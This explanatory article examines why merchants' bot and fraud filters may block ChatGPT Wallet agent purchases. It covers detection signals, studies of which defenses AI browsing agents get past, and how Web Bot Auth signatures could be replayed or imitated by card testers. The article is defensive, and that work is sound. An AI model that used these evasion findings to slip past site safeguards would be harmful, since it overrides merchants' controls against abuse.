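# Why merchants' fraud and bot filters can block ChatGPT Wallet purchases

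## The ChatGPT Wallet launch and the warning about blocked purchases

ChatGPT Wallet is a digital wallet that lets an AI agent pay for goods on ordinary retail websites. An AI agent here is software that can open web pages, fill in forms and press buttons on someone's behalf. An agent purchase is an order that such an agent places on a merchant's site for a user who has authorized it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched the wallet on 13 November 2026 with the card networks American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

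The agent shops on the same website and pays at the same checkout as a person would, so merchants need no new payment method. But many online shops screen out automated visitors, because ticket touts, scrapers and card thieves use automation, and many check each order for signs of fraud before accepting it. On the day of the launch, OpenAI warned that some sites might block its agents by mistake and that fraud systems might reject orders that users had approved.

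### Terms of the launch

The wallet works first in dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents, although OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also describes it as a wallet for agents in ChatGPT Work and Codex. At launch, OpenAI offered it only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, one of its paid plans, who were 18 or older and held an eligible US-issued card. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) lists the eligible cards as Visa, Mastercard and American Express. The first group may have been smaller, since a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) described it as "a limited number" of those subscribers.

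The launch reached a small fraction of the 1.2 billion people who, by OpenAI's count, use ChatGPT each week. The company said it was starting small to learn. Luke Gebb, who heads global innovation at American Express, used similar language in a statement that appears in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Early estimates of how often agent purchases fail will therefore be based only on paying subscribers in one country. A typical merchant may also see so few of these orders that it has little reason yet to adjust its filters.

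The wallet was OpenAI's second attempt at shopping in about a year. *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, presented it as a renewed push after Instant Checkout, which OpenAI retired in March 2026. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a deal that would let users link Visa cards to ChatGPT, with OpenAI supplying the agents and Visa providing payment authorization and fraud monitoring.

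### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a dot to buy a pair of running shoes. The user has already added a card to the wallet, which they only have to do once. The dot goes to a shop's website, finds the shoes in the right size and puts them in the basket.

Before each payment, the user sees the items, the total and the selected card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates an approval record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

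The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiration date. The dot enters the token on the merchant's checkout page, where a person would type a card number, and the charge goes to the user's real card. Neither the merchant nor the agent sees the real card details. OpenAI called ChatGPT Wallet the first wallet to combine that protection with a security check on every purchase.

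The sale is between the user and the shop. According to Newsroom America's summary of the terms, businesses keep control of pricing, fulfillment, returns and customer service, while users keep their card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now. The approval on the user's phone confirms that the user wants the shoes at that price, but the merchant doesn't have to sell them, and its own checks still apply.

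OpenAI said it expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely to their agent, within limits they set in advance on spending, categories of goods or a period of time. In the launch version, a person has reviewed the basket shortly before payment. A merchant could not assume that about a delegated purchase, so it might have to rely more on its fraud checks.

### The companies between the agent and the goods

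A card payment on the web involves several companies, most of which the shopper never notices. Each can affect whether the order arrives.

| Party | Its part in an agent purchase |
|---|---|
| Merchant | Runs the shop, sets the rules for visitors and ships the goods |
| Edge service | A content delivery network or web firewall that handles requests before they reach the merchant's own servers, and can turn a visitor away |
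| Fraud vendor | Sells fraud scoring, an estimate of how likely an order is to be fraudulent, which the merchant uses to accept, review or decline it |
| Payment provider | Processes card payments for the merchant |
| Card network | Carries the payment request to the issuer and supplies the payment token |
| Issuer | The bank or company that issued the user's card, which approves or declines each charge |

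The roles overlap. American Express runs a network and also issues many of the cards on it, and some payment providers sell fraud scoring along with payment processing. A large retailer may write its own fraud rules instead of buying a fraud tool from a vendor.

OpenAI named four fraud vendors (Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd) and three payment providers (Stripe, Adyen and Checkout.com) as partners. These partnerships let OpenAI reach many merchants at once, but it does not control whether a purchase is blocked. Merchants can set their own thresholds, and those who use other suppliers are not covered.

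### What OpenAI warned of

OpenAI wrote that websites wanting to accept the wallet's payments must ensure that agents are "not inadvertently blocked" and that payment and risk software recognizes agents' legitimate orders. A blocked agent may never reach the checkout. Even if an agent gets that far, a risk system can flag its legitimate purchase as fraud, and the order can be declined, or cancelled after it is placed.

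A few lines earlier in the same announcement, OpenAI had described the wallet as a way to pay that businesses can accept "with their existing systems". That description is compatible with the warning only on a narrow reading of "existing systems". A payment token has the format of a card number, so an existing checkout page can take it. But the merchant's firewall may still block the agent from reaching that page, and its fraud rules may still reject the order. OpenAI was asking merchants to do some work on both problems, and it published a Commerce Partner Playbook for them on the same day.

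In *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, published on the security news site Help Net Security, Pogorelec (2026) argued that merchants will have to do most of the adjusting. A shop that tuned its defenses to stop automated checkout must now distinguish the bots it wants from those it doesn't. Pogorelec also noted that tokens fit existing checkout flows, but the risk software in front of those flows may still reject the order.

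Constantin, writing for The Next Web, repeated OpenAI's warning that some websites may unintentionally block agent purchases and that risk systems can flag legitimate ones as fraud. Constantin also discussed companies that deliberately keep agents out, which the warning does not cover.

Neither article gives a failure rate or describes a Wallet purchase that failed. The Next Web published at 3:45 pm GMT on launch day and Help Net Security half an hour later, when almost nobody had used the product. Both took the warning from OpenAI's announcement, so they don't confirm it independently. They do establish that OpenAI publicly said it expected some purchases to fail for these reasons. That expectation deserves to be taken seriously, because a company has little motive to invent a weakness in its own new product, but it doesn't show how often purchases will fail.

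### Where a purchase can stop

The running shoes can fail to arrive for at least five reasons, which arise in roughly this order:

1. Site access. The dot must load the shop's pages before it can do anything else. The edge service, or the merchant's own bot detection (software that judges whether a visitor is automated), may block it or present a challenge that only a person is supposed to pass.
2. Completing the checkout page. The dot is on the site but has to enter an address, choose a delivery option and perhaps deal with a pop-up window or a demand to create an account. It may get stuck or make a mistake without any filter having intervened.
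3. The merchant's fraud check. Fraud scoring may rate the order as too risky, and the merchant then declines it or holds it for review. When the order was legitimate, this is a false decline.
4. The issuer's decision. The payment request travels through the network to the issuer, which may refuse the charge for suspected fraud or for an everyday reason such as a lack of available credit.
5. Later cancellation. The shop confirms the order, reviews it afterwards and cancels it before shipping.

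Some merchants score an order for fraud risk before they ask the issuer for approval, and others do so afterwards. Bot detection can run at checkout as well as when a visitor first arrives at the site.

OpenAI's warning covers site access, the fraud check and later cancellation. It probably covers the issuer's decision too, though "decline" is ambiguous because a shopper whose payment fails often cannot tell whether the merchant's fraud software or the card's issuer refused it. The warning does not cover whether the agent can operate the checkout page. A merchant could follow all of OpenAI's advice and still lose the sale because the agent could not use the delivery menu.

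How much a blocked purchase inconveniences the user depends on when it is blocked. If the shop blocks it at the start, the user has approved nothing and can still buy directly from the site. If the shop cancels the order later, the cancellation can come hours or days afterward, when the user has stopped looking for shoes and the sale may have ended.

### Accidental blocks and deliberate refusals

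A block is unintended when the merchant would have wanted the order but its software mistook the agent for something else, and a deliberate refusal when the merchant has chosen not to allow agents on its site. Parvez (2026) drew a similar distinction in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, published in the technology magazine Engadget shortly before the launch. He wrote that sites may stop agents for security reasons, mistake them for scrapers, or block them manually.

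Muse, Meta's personal agent, has met both kinds of obstacle. On the website of Walmart, a Meta partner, it ran into checks that the company says were not designed to stop it. Amazon restricts Muse on purpose. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Engadget article, reports both cases. The Walmart case is a documented example of the kind of problem OpenAI warned about, although it involved another company's agent. It also suggests that support from a retailer's leaders is not enough to prevent such problems. Later in November, Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) listed Walmart among the sites that welcome agents.

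Many companies were already deliberately refusing agents before the wallet launched. Three days before the launch, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported that some retail sites had accepted shopping agents while others, including Amazon, had blocked them. United Airlines announced its own restrictions on 11 November, and Constantin also named the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan. Some refusals are only partial. American Express helped build ChatGPT Wallet, but two weeks after the launch it told customers that agents that sign in to their accounts with their credentials might no longer be able to connect.

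A merchant can fix an accidental block by allowlisting, which means setting its filter to admit a named and verified visitor. Allowlisting won't resolve a deliberate refusal, because the merchant doesn't want to admit the agent, so the merchant has to change its policy or a court has to force it to. The two kinds of block can look the same to the user, and sometimes to outside observers as well. The airline Delta told TechCrunch that it had no integration for booking through third-party agents, according to InternetUA, but did not confirm whether it deliberately blocks particular agents. Measuring how often filters wrongly stop agent purchases would require finding out what the merchant intended in each failed purchase.

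## How retail sites detect automated visitors

Online shops were filtering out automated visitors long before AI agents could shop. Their bot detection looks for signs that a program is operating the browser. An agent purchase shows these signs because a program is in fact operating it, even when the user wants the goods and intends to pay.

### The abuse that filters target

Most automated abuse of a shop involves no break-in. The attacker uses the login page, the product pages and the checkout for their normal purposes, but with stolen details or at a volume no customer would reach. OWASP's *Automated Threats to Web Applications*, a catalog from a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, lists 21 kinds of such abuse. Four of them matter most here:

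- Card testing, which OWASP calls carding. Someone with a batch of stolen card numbers tries them in small purchases to find out which ones still work.
- Account takeover. A program tries stolen usernames and passwords on the login page until some of them open an account, which may have a saved card.
- Bulk buying, or scalping. Bots buy scarce goods such as concert tickets faster than people can, usually for resale.
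- Scraping. A program copies prices, product descriptions or other content for use elsewhere.

Individually, these acts are hard to distinguish from ordinary shopping, because a card tester's payment looks like any small purchase and a takeover attempt looks like any login. Filters therefore look for repetition, speed and the traces that automation software leaves.

Many estimates of the scale of this abuse come from companies that sell protection against it. The FBI, which does not sell such protection, received reports of $359.7 million in losses to account takeover in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That figure covers every kind of account and every method, so the share caused by bots that attack shops is unknown.

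### The signals a site collects

A site first receives a visitor's network address, then the details of the encrypted connection, then the headers of the page request. Once the page has loaded, its scripts can collect more information, and the site builds up a record of the visitor's behavior.

A site sends its pages to the visitor's network address, or IP address. Reputation services record which addresses belong to data centers and which have sent abusive traffic. Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues used one of these services to label the addresses of AI agents they sent to their own test sites (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). One was ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses from the cloud and was available before the wallet. The service classed 88% of its addresses as data-center addresses and flagged 14% for abuse. Both figures were zero for the researchers'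 own laptops.

To set up an encrypted connection, the browser sends a message listing the encryption methods it supports. Its contents vary with the software, so a site can condense them into a short code, most often in a format called JA4, and use it as a fingerprint. ChatGPT Agent listed 28 encryption methods, more than most tools in the test, and no other tool had the same fingerprint.

This fingerprint can also depend on the computer running the agent. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that the most useful difference between agents at this layer was the order in which they offered their encryption methods. The researchers attributed this to the agents' host machines, since Chrome changes the order according to the hardware.

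Every page request includes HTTP headers, short lines of text that give the browser's name and version, the preferred language and the kind of content requested. A site can check them for gaps and contradictions. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents always identified their browser as headless Chrome, which is Google's browser running without a visible window. None of them stated a preferred language, although browsers normally do.

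Once the page has loaded, a script can read properties of the browser and the device, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Some automation tools also set a flag that marks the browser as automated. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Vekaria and Shafiq, 2026) reported the same two values from a separate experiment, and a font list that contained only Calibri. An ordinary customer's laptop is unlikely to have all three of these properties.

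Scripts can also record how the visitor moves the mouse, types and scrolls. People move the pointer in continuous, curved paths. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents, all of which produced mouse events only when they clicked, with the pointer landing directly on the target. ChatGPT Agent pasted text into fields instead of typing it. The human participants typed more slowly than any of the agents, and the time between their keystrokes varied far more.

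Some of these signs may not last. Kang and colleagues tested newer models and recorded pointer movement between clicks from the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents. A detector that relied on the absence of this movement would need to use a different sign.

### From signals to a decision

Bot detection usually combines the signals into a score, and the merchant decides what to do at each score level. Cloudflare, an edge service that 22.7% of websites used in May 2026, outlines its method in *Bot detection engines*. One component compares each request with a database of known malicious fingerprints, and another runs a hidden script in the visitor's browser to look for automation tools. A machine-learning model trained on traffic from across Cloudflare's network makes most detections. Large customers can add a component that compares each request with the usual traffic on their own site.

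Cloudflare gives visitors a score from 1 to 99 that reflects the estimated probability that they are human. The company's *Bot scores* labels 1 as automated, 2 to 29 as likely automated and 30 to 99 as likely human. Merchants write rules that allow, challenge or block visitors according to their score. A challenge may be a puzzle or an automatic check of the browser.

Three shops using the same Cloudflare product could treat the same dot differently. Suppose a dot trying to buy running shoes receives a score of 12. One shop challenges every visitor scoring below 30, so the dot has to pass a test. Another blocks everyone below 30, so the dot never sees a product page. The third blocks only visitors with a score of 1, so it lets the dot in.

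A shop might also block an agent whose order it accepted last week, even though nobody at the shop has changed a setting. Cloudflare often retrains its model and warns that scores may shift as the model learns, so it advises customers to review their rules periodically.

The score estimates whether a visitor is human, so a low score for a dot, which is automated, would be correct. If the merchant wanted the order, the mistake is in a rule that treats all automation as abuse. A more accurate detector would not fix that rule and might make the problem worse, since it would give more agents low scores. Cloudflare has a separate category for verified bots, which it describes as non-malicious automated traffic, and a merchant can treat those differently.

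Some detectors have no category for agents. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of model trained to label visitors as human or bot. When Claude, Anthropic's AI model, operated a Chrome browser, three of the models labeled between 30% and 39% of its sessions as human, and the fourth labeled all of them as bots. The detectors that the researchers retrained with a third label for agents recognized every agent session.

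That perfect result came from easy conditions. All 1,025 agent sessions came from one agent, Claude, and the bots were simulated. The human recordings showed people solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude filled in forms and read pages. The inconsistency among the two-label models is more relevant to shoppers. It suggests that one shop's filter may admit an agent as a person while another's blocks the same agent as a bot, depending on the model each supplier has trained.

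### Why an authorized agent looks suspicious

None of these studies tested a dot, so it isn't known how closely a dot resembles ChatGPT Agent. But any cloud agent that operates a browser is likely to share some of ChatGPT Agent's features, and several of those features also appear in the abuse that filters target.

One signal is the visitor's IP address. A cloud agent's users share a pool of data-center addresses. If fifty people ask their agents to buy from the same shop on the same afternoon, the shop may see fifty orders, with fifty different cards, from a handful of addresses. Card testing can produce the same pattern. If one user abuses a shop, the address may also become suspect for everyone else who shares it.

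Browser fingerprints can also reveal automated visitors. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 56 students using their own computers produced 57 fingerprints in 546 sessions. ChatGPT Agent produced seven in 1,000 sessions, and one of them appeared in 64% of those sessions. A filter that looks for one machine posing as many customers would find much the same pattern in a popular agent's traffic.

Agents also fill in forms quickly. An agent that already has the user's name and address can paste each into its field without the pauses of someone typing. A program working through a list of stolen cards can do the same, because it also has its data ready.

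A returning customer usually has cookies from earlier visits, which can count in the customer's favor. Cloudflare, for example, uses a cookie to follow a visitor's pattern of requests, which steadies the visitor's score and reduces false alarms. Fayolle and colleagues found that two of their six agents, BrowserUse and Crawl4AI, started with a fresh browser each time unless the user configured them otherwise. ChatGPT Agent kept its cookies between sessions, but even an agent that does this has no history with a shop on its first visit.

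Many people show one sign of automation. Someone using a VPN may have a data-center address, a password manager fills in forms instantly, and a private browsing window starts without cookies. Few people show all of these signs at once, but an agent might, so a system that adds up weak signals can give it a poor score even though no single signal would justify a block.

### How accurately three studies identified agents

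Fayolle and colleagues tested existing filters as well as fingerprints. In January and February 2026, they asked six agents (ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, OpenClaw, BrowserUse, Skyvern and Crawl4AI) to submit a short form on versions of a simple website with different defenses. For comparison, the researchers visited the sites themselves and also sent older scraping and automation tools. The final dataset held 1,383 visits.

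Two of the defenses were basic: a robots.txt file, in which a site's owner asks automated visitors to stay away, and a filter that checks the browser name in the headers. Neither stopped any of the six agents. The others were Google's reCAPTCHA, a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo, a computing task called Anubis and several Cloudflare tools. OpenClaw got through every defense, including two that combined several of these. So did Claude for Chrome when it ran on one of the two models tested. Prosopo's CAPTCHA stopped or stalled most of the rest.

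ChatGPT Agent passed every defense except Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA, and the combination of defenses that included it. Turnstile never explicitly refused the agent. The page stayed in its checking state until the agent gave up or tried something else, so a user whose purchase stopped this way would probably see only a stalled agent. ChatGPT Agent was also the only one of the six agents tested that signed its requests to show who operated it, but this did not get it past Turnstile. The test took place on a test site about nine months before the wallet's launch and involved no purchase.

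The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the tool behind each visit. With all the signals combined, it was right 99.3% of the time. The agents that got through every defense left identifiable traces that those defenses either didn't check or didn't act on.

Wang and colleagues focused on behavior. They built a website with three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum) and ran seven agents through them, 1,000 times each. Fayolle and colleagues also studied four of these agents: ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and Skyvern. The other three were OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus.

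Browser properties alone often failed to distinguish the agents, because three of them could run in the same browser on the same computer and look identical. Mouse movement, typing and scrolling distinguished nearly all the agents from people and from one another. When the classifier combined both kinds of signal, it needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and most agents finished a task within three minutes. A shop that used this method could therefore recognize an agent partway through a purchase.

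The same study tested Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. Six of the seven agents still completed the tasks with the controls on. Only Manus was fully unable to, and the researchers suspect that Cloudflare recognized it because it identifies itself. If they are right, the filter stopped an agent that disclosed its identity and missed agents that didn't. The result doesn't extend to Cloudflare's paid products, which use more detection methods. The researchers' own classifier detected all seven agents, but they had trained it on those agents and that website, an advantage Cloudflare didn't have.

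Kang and colleagues ran each of six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) through seven test pages 30 times. For comparison, the study also included 30 people who visited the same pages and three conventional web crawlers. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents were nearly identical at the network level. A classifier never correctly identified Gemini when it used only the encrypted connection or only the headers, but it made no errors with behavioral signals.

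The table compares the results by type of signal. Wang and colleagues reported F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses members of a group or wrongly includes others.

| Signals used | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Wang and colleagues (F1 score) | Kang and colleagues (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% | – | – |
| Encrypted connection | 45.4% | – | 76.7% |
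| HTTP headers | Included in browser properties | – | 82.0% |
| Timing of requests | – | – | 85.7% |
| Browser properties | 93.1% | 0.82 | – |
| Mouse, typing and scrolling | – | 0.999 | 100% |
| All signals the study combined | 99.3% | 1.00 | 100% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the agents, tasks and methods differed, but in each, combining signals worked better than relying on the network alone. This affects where a purchase stops, because a filter that has to decide on the first page request has only the weaker signals. In the study by Kang and colleagues, the combined classifier's F1 score was only a little above 0.6 after three requests.

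A near-perfect score on a test site also doesn't mean a classifier will do as well in a shop. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behavior alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. With browser properties included, the score stayed above 0.93. A merchant's checkout would likewise be new to the classifier, as would any agent missing from its training data.

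This evidence is weakest on human visitors. Fayolle and colleagues used their own visits from two Linux laptops as the human baseline. Kang and colleagues had their 30 participants use a researcher's laptop to protect their privacy, so all the network and browser signals came from one machine. Only Wang and colleagues observed people on their own devices, all of them undergraduates at one university.

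Samples like these are too small to show how often such a system mistakes a customer for a bot. Thirty human sessions without an error are statistically compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%. Even a 1% rate would affect 1,000 people a day at a shop with 100,000 daily visitors.

### What happens at real shops

All three studies used websites that the researchers had built. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) instead visited the home pages of 555 real merchants on 30 September 2026. They used a simple program and an automated browser on each site, and both openly named their operator.

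At 105 of the sites (18.9%), neither visitor could read the home page. The share was 29.2% among retailers and 8.4% among hotels and similar businesses. Some of those pages may have been unavailable to everyone. A stricter count includes only the 76 sites (13.7%) that returned a challenge, a block page or an error to both visitors.

Twenty-five sites let the simple program in but challenged or refused the browser, and ten did the opposite. In total, 119 sites challenged or refused at least one of the two visitors, and a single bot-management service accounted for 61 of those. A change to that company's default settings could therefore affect agents at many shops at once.

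These rates do not measure how often ChatGPT Wallet purchases fail. The researchers loaded only home pages and bought nothing. Their automated visitors were unknown to the sites and carried no signature, and a site that blocks an unfamiliar bot may admit a verified one. They also didn't visit the sites with an ordinary browser for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether a site was rejecting bots, everyone, or visitors from Canada, where the test ran. The census does show that a visitor that identifies itself as automated can fail to load the home page at a substantial minority of shops.

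### Detection does not establish authorization

Even if a shop's filter identified every agent correctly, the shop would still not know whether a user had authorized the purchase. A ChatGPT subscriber might ask an agent for one pair of running shoes. A thief who had taken over the subscriber's account could send the same agent for the same shoes, and a reseller could send several agents to buy every pair in stock. The IP address, the browser and the way the agent fills in forms could be the same in all three cases, because they come from the agent's software and servers. The shop might still detect the reseller from the size of the order.

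The classifiers in these studies learned which tool had made a visit. The studies were not designed to determine whether anyone had authorized the visit, and none of the training data recorded that. Choudhary and colleagues state that the signal they detected is a by-product of browser automation and not evidence of how an agent reasons. The signal can't show what the user wants either. Fayolle and colleagues acknowledge that a site may want to admit an agent that is booking a train ticket while keeping other bots out, and they argue that current definitions of a bot don't allow for that.

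A classifier only infers an agent's name from its resemblance to known agents. Anyone can run an open-source agent such as Browser Use, so recognizing it doesn't identify its operator. Since the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents look almost the same at the network level, a merchant who used network fingerprints to allowlist one of them might also admit the others. Signed requests give a site stronger evidence of who operates an agent, but identifying the operator doesn't show what a particular user has approved.

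In a ChatGPT Wallet purchase, the edge service admits or blocks the dot when the dot requests its first page. The user has not approved anything at that point, so the shop has no approval record to check.

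## How signed requests identify a shopping agent

A merchant that wants a dot's order has to tell the dot from other automated visitors. OpenAI has the dot sign its requests using Web Bot Auth, a method that lets a site verify who operates an automated visitor. Usually the merchant's edge service checks the signature and then follows the merchant's rule for that operator. A forged signature fails the check, but the merchant's settings can also block a request with a genuine one.

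### Why addresses and names don't identify an agent

Sites have long recognized well-behaved bots by their IP addresses or by the name in their User-Agent header. Both methods are easy to set up, since a shop can admit every visitor whose address is on a published list or who gives a certain name.

At a meeting in July 2025, OpenAI told the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, why it objected to lists of IP addresses. *OpenAI Use Case*, a short slide presentation by Panero, called the lists "brittle and clunky" because they change frequently. When an operator moves its agents to new servers, a site with an old list may block them until someone updates the list. Another customer of the same data center may also receive the old addresses, and the agent's access with them.

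OpenAI is similarly cautious about its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. It publishes the addresses of GPTBot, which collects training data for its models. But in guidance for advertisers, it tells sites not to rely solely on addresses they have recently seen in their logs.

Names are weaker evidence than addresses because the sender writes them, so a scraper can call itself GPTBot. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes self-reported headers as easily spoofed, and Panero made the same objection to any special header an operator might invent.

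ChatGPT's agent may not send a distinctive name. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison recorded a request from it whose User-Agent header described an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. In later tests, Kang and colleagues recorded headless Chrome, which wouldn't have pointed to OpenAI either.

### How Web Bot Auth works

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign text. It publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key signed that exact text. Changing one character makes the check fail, and nobody can use the public key to create signatures. A shop can therefore recognize OpenAI's signature without sharing a secret with OpenAI.

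HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an IETF standard, applies this technique to web requests. The sender chooses parts of the request, arranges them in a fixed format, signs the result and attaches the signature as a header. The standard doesn't specify how the site obtains the public key. Panero told the IETF that the standard "requires manual key setup", which doesn't scale because thousands of shops would each have to install a key for every agent operator and replace it whenever the operator changed keys.

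Web Bot Auth solves this with a common place to look. Each operator publishes its public keys at the same path on its own domain, and each request names the domain. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website owners, every request from its cloud browser carries three headers:

- Signature-Agent names the domain that publishes the keys, which for OpenAI is chatgpt.com.
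- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the agent signed and the details needed to check them.
- Signature contains the signature itself.

OpenAI's public keys are on chatgpt.com in a file called http-message-signatures-directory. The file is in the .well-known folder, where websites keep information that other software needs to find automatically.

### Checking one request

Castle, a company that sells bot and fraud detection, sent OpenAI's agent to a test page in August 2025 and published the signed request that its server received. OpenAI's help page still listed the same three headers and the same domain in November 2026. Web Bot Auth was a draft when Castle ran its test, so other details of the format may have changed since.

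The request was a POST, the type that a browser typically uses to submit a form. A site would check it as follows:

1. Read what the agent signed. Signature-Input lists four fields: the site's host name, the type of request, the path of the page and the Signature-Agent header. It also gives a key ID, a creation time, an expiry time, a tag, the name of the signing algorithm and a nonce, which is a random value meant to be used once.
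2. Find the key. The site downloads OpenAI's key file, or uses a stored copy, and picks the key whose ID matches. That key had its own period of validity, from 1 January to 8 August 2025.
3. Check the tag, the times and the nonce. The tag has to be "web-bot-auth", which marks what the signature is for. The current time has to fall between the creation and expiry times, and the site should reject a nonce that it has already seen.
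4. Rebuild the signed text from the request that actually arrived.
5. Verify the signature. The site runs Ed25519, the signing algorithm, on the rebuilt text, the signature and the public key. The result is either valid or invalid.
6. Apply the merchant's rule for agents from chatgpt.com.

The text the site rebuilds in step 4 has five parts. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and convert to 13:01:38 and 14:01:38 UTC on 1 August 2025.

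| Part of the signed text | Value in Castle's request |
|---|---|
| Host name | The domain of the test site |
| Type of request | POST |
| Path | /info_device |
| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com |
| Signature details | The list of signed fields, created=1754053298, expires=1754056898, and the key ID, nonce, tag and algorithm |

A card tester might try to pass as a dot by copying the three headers from a genuine request. If the card tester sent them to a different shop, the check would fail because the host name in the rebuilt text would change. Sending them to the same page of the same shop could work for up to an hour if the shop ignored nonces, but the card tester would first have to obtain a signed request, and encryption hides those in transit. The signature Willison recorded was also valid for an hour, but the request reached the server about two seconds after the agent signed it, so a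 much shorter limit would probably have been enough.

The card tester could also register a domain, publish a key there and sign requests with it. Those signatures would be valid, but they would prove only that someone with that domain's key had signed the requests. A shop that admitted every visitor with a valid signature would admit anyone willing to set up a domain, so the rule in step 6 has to name the operators the merchant trusts.

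None of the four signed fields includes the body of the request, which is where a checkout form usually carries the delivery address, the quantity and the card number. Castle's article describes the signature as tied to the request's content, but that description is broader than the header Castle captured supports. RFC 9421 does allow a sender to sign a digest of the body, so OpenAI could add this. Encryption already protects the order on its way to the shop or its edge service, but the merchant couldn't later use this kind of signature to prove what the agent had ordered.

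### What merchants have to configure

In its Commerce Partner Playbook, OpenAI asks merchants to keep their content delivery networks and firewalls from blocking requests signed with Web Bot Auth, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. Pogorelec described the task as configuring these systems to recognize Web Bot Auth. Merchants need to do both, because a firewall that ignores signatures treats the agent as an unidentified bot, and one that recognizes them may still have a rule that blocks the agent.

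This is less work than OpenAI asked of merchants for Instant Checkout, because a dot doesn't need a direct connection to the merchant's systems. With Instant Checkout, ChatGPT sent orders directly to those systems, so merchants had to implement a protocol or connect through Stripe, as PyTorchKR explains.

The help page gives instructions for Cloudflare, the edge service provider Akamai, the bot detection company HUMAN, and the website host Vercel. All four verify OpenAI's signatures automatically.

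| Service | Name of OpenAI's agent | What OpenAI tells the merchant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | "dots, OpenAI" in the agent settings, "ChatGPT Operator" in firewall rules | Set the agent to Allow, or write a firewall rule that admits it |
| Akamai | ChatGPT Agent | Create a custom category for this bot and set its action to Allow |
| HUMAN | ChatGPT Agent | Switch on the rule for this bot and select Allow, or review its permissions in the AgenticTrust product |
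| Vercel | ChatGPT Agent, with the identifier chatgpt-operator | Nothing |

In its instructions for HUMAN, OpenAI also encourages sites to admit its verified agent to sign-in and checkout pages. Account thieves and card testers use those pages, so a shop may have stricter rules there than elsewhere. Dots can't complete a purchase if a merchant admits them only to its product pages.

Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* explains that the option "Allow (do not block)" adds no blocking. If the option works the same way for individual agents, it removes one obstacle but leaves the merchant's other rules in force, including any that block visitors with low bot scores. A firewall rule can go further, because the merchant can set it to skip other checks for requests with the agent's detection ID. A shop that already filters by score would probably need the firewall rule.

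A merchant whose edge service doesn't recognize the agent can verify the signatures itself. Cloudflare publishes code for this in several programming languages, and Castle demonstrated the check in a few lines of code. The merchant also has to keep its copy of OpenAI's keys up to date. The key in Castle's example was due to expire a week after the test, so a shop that had copied it into its software could soon have started rejecting genuine requests.

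### What happens if the merchant changes nothing

The default depends on the service. OpenAI tells Vercel's customers that they need no additional configuration. It tells merchants using Akamai or HUMAN to choose Allow explicitly, but doesn't say what happens to a recognized agent if they leave the settings alone.

Cloudflare divides AI bots into three groups. Search bots index pages to answer questions later, Training bots collect material for AI models, and Agent bots act in real time on a person's behalf. Site owners can block each group everywhere, block it only on pages with ads, or allow it. For domains that joined on or after 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks Agent bots by default on pages with ads, according to its *Changelog*.

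A new shop with ads on its product pages might therefore block agents without anyone there deciding to. Checkout pages rarely carry ads, but an agent usually has to open a product page first. Cloudflare detects pages with ads automatically, so the merchant may not know which parts of its site the block covers. For older shops, the treatment of agents depends on the settings they already had.

Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), published nine days before the wallet's launch, announced new controls for personal agents. A site owner can now set a separate policy for each of the most prominent ones. The "dots, OpenAI" setting is one of these controls, so a merchant can admit dots while continuing to block other agents.

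### Why a signed request can still fail

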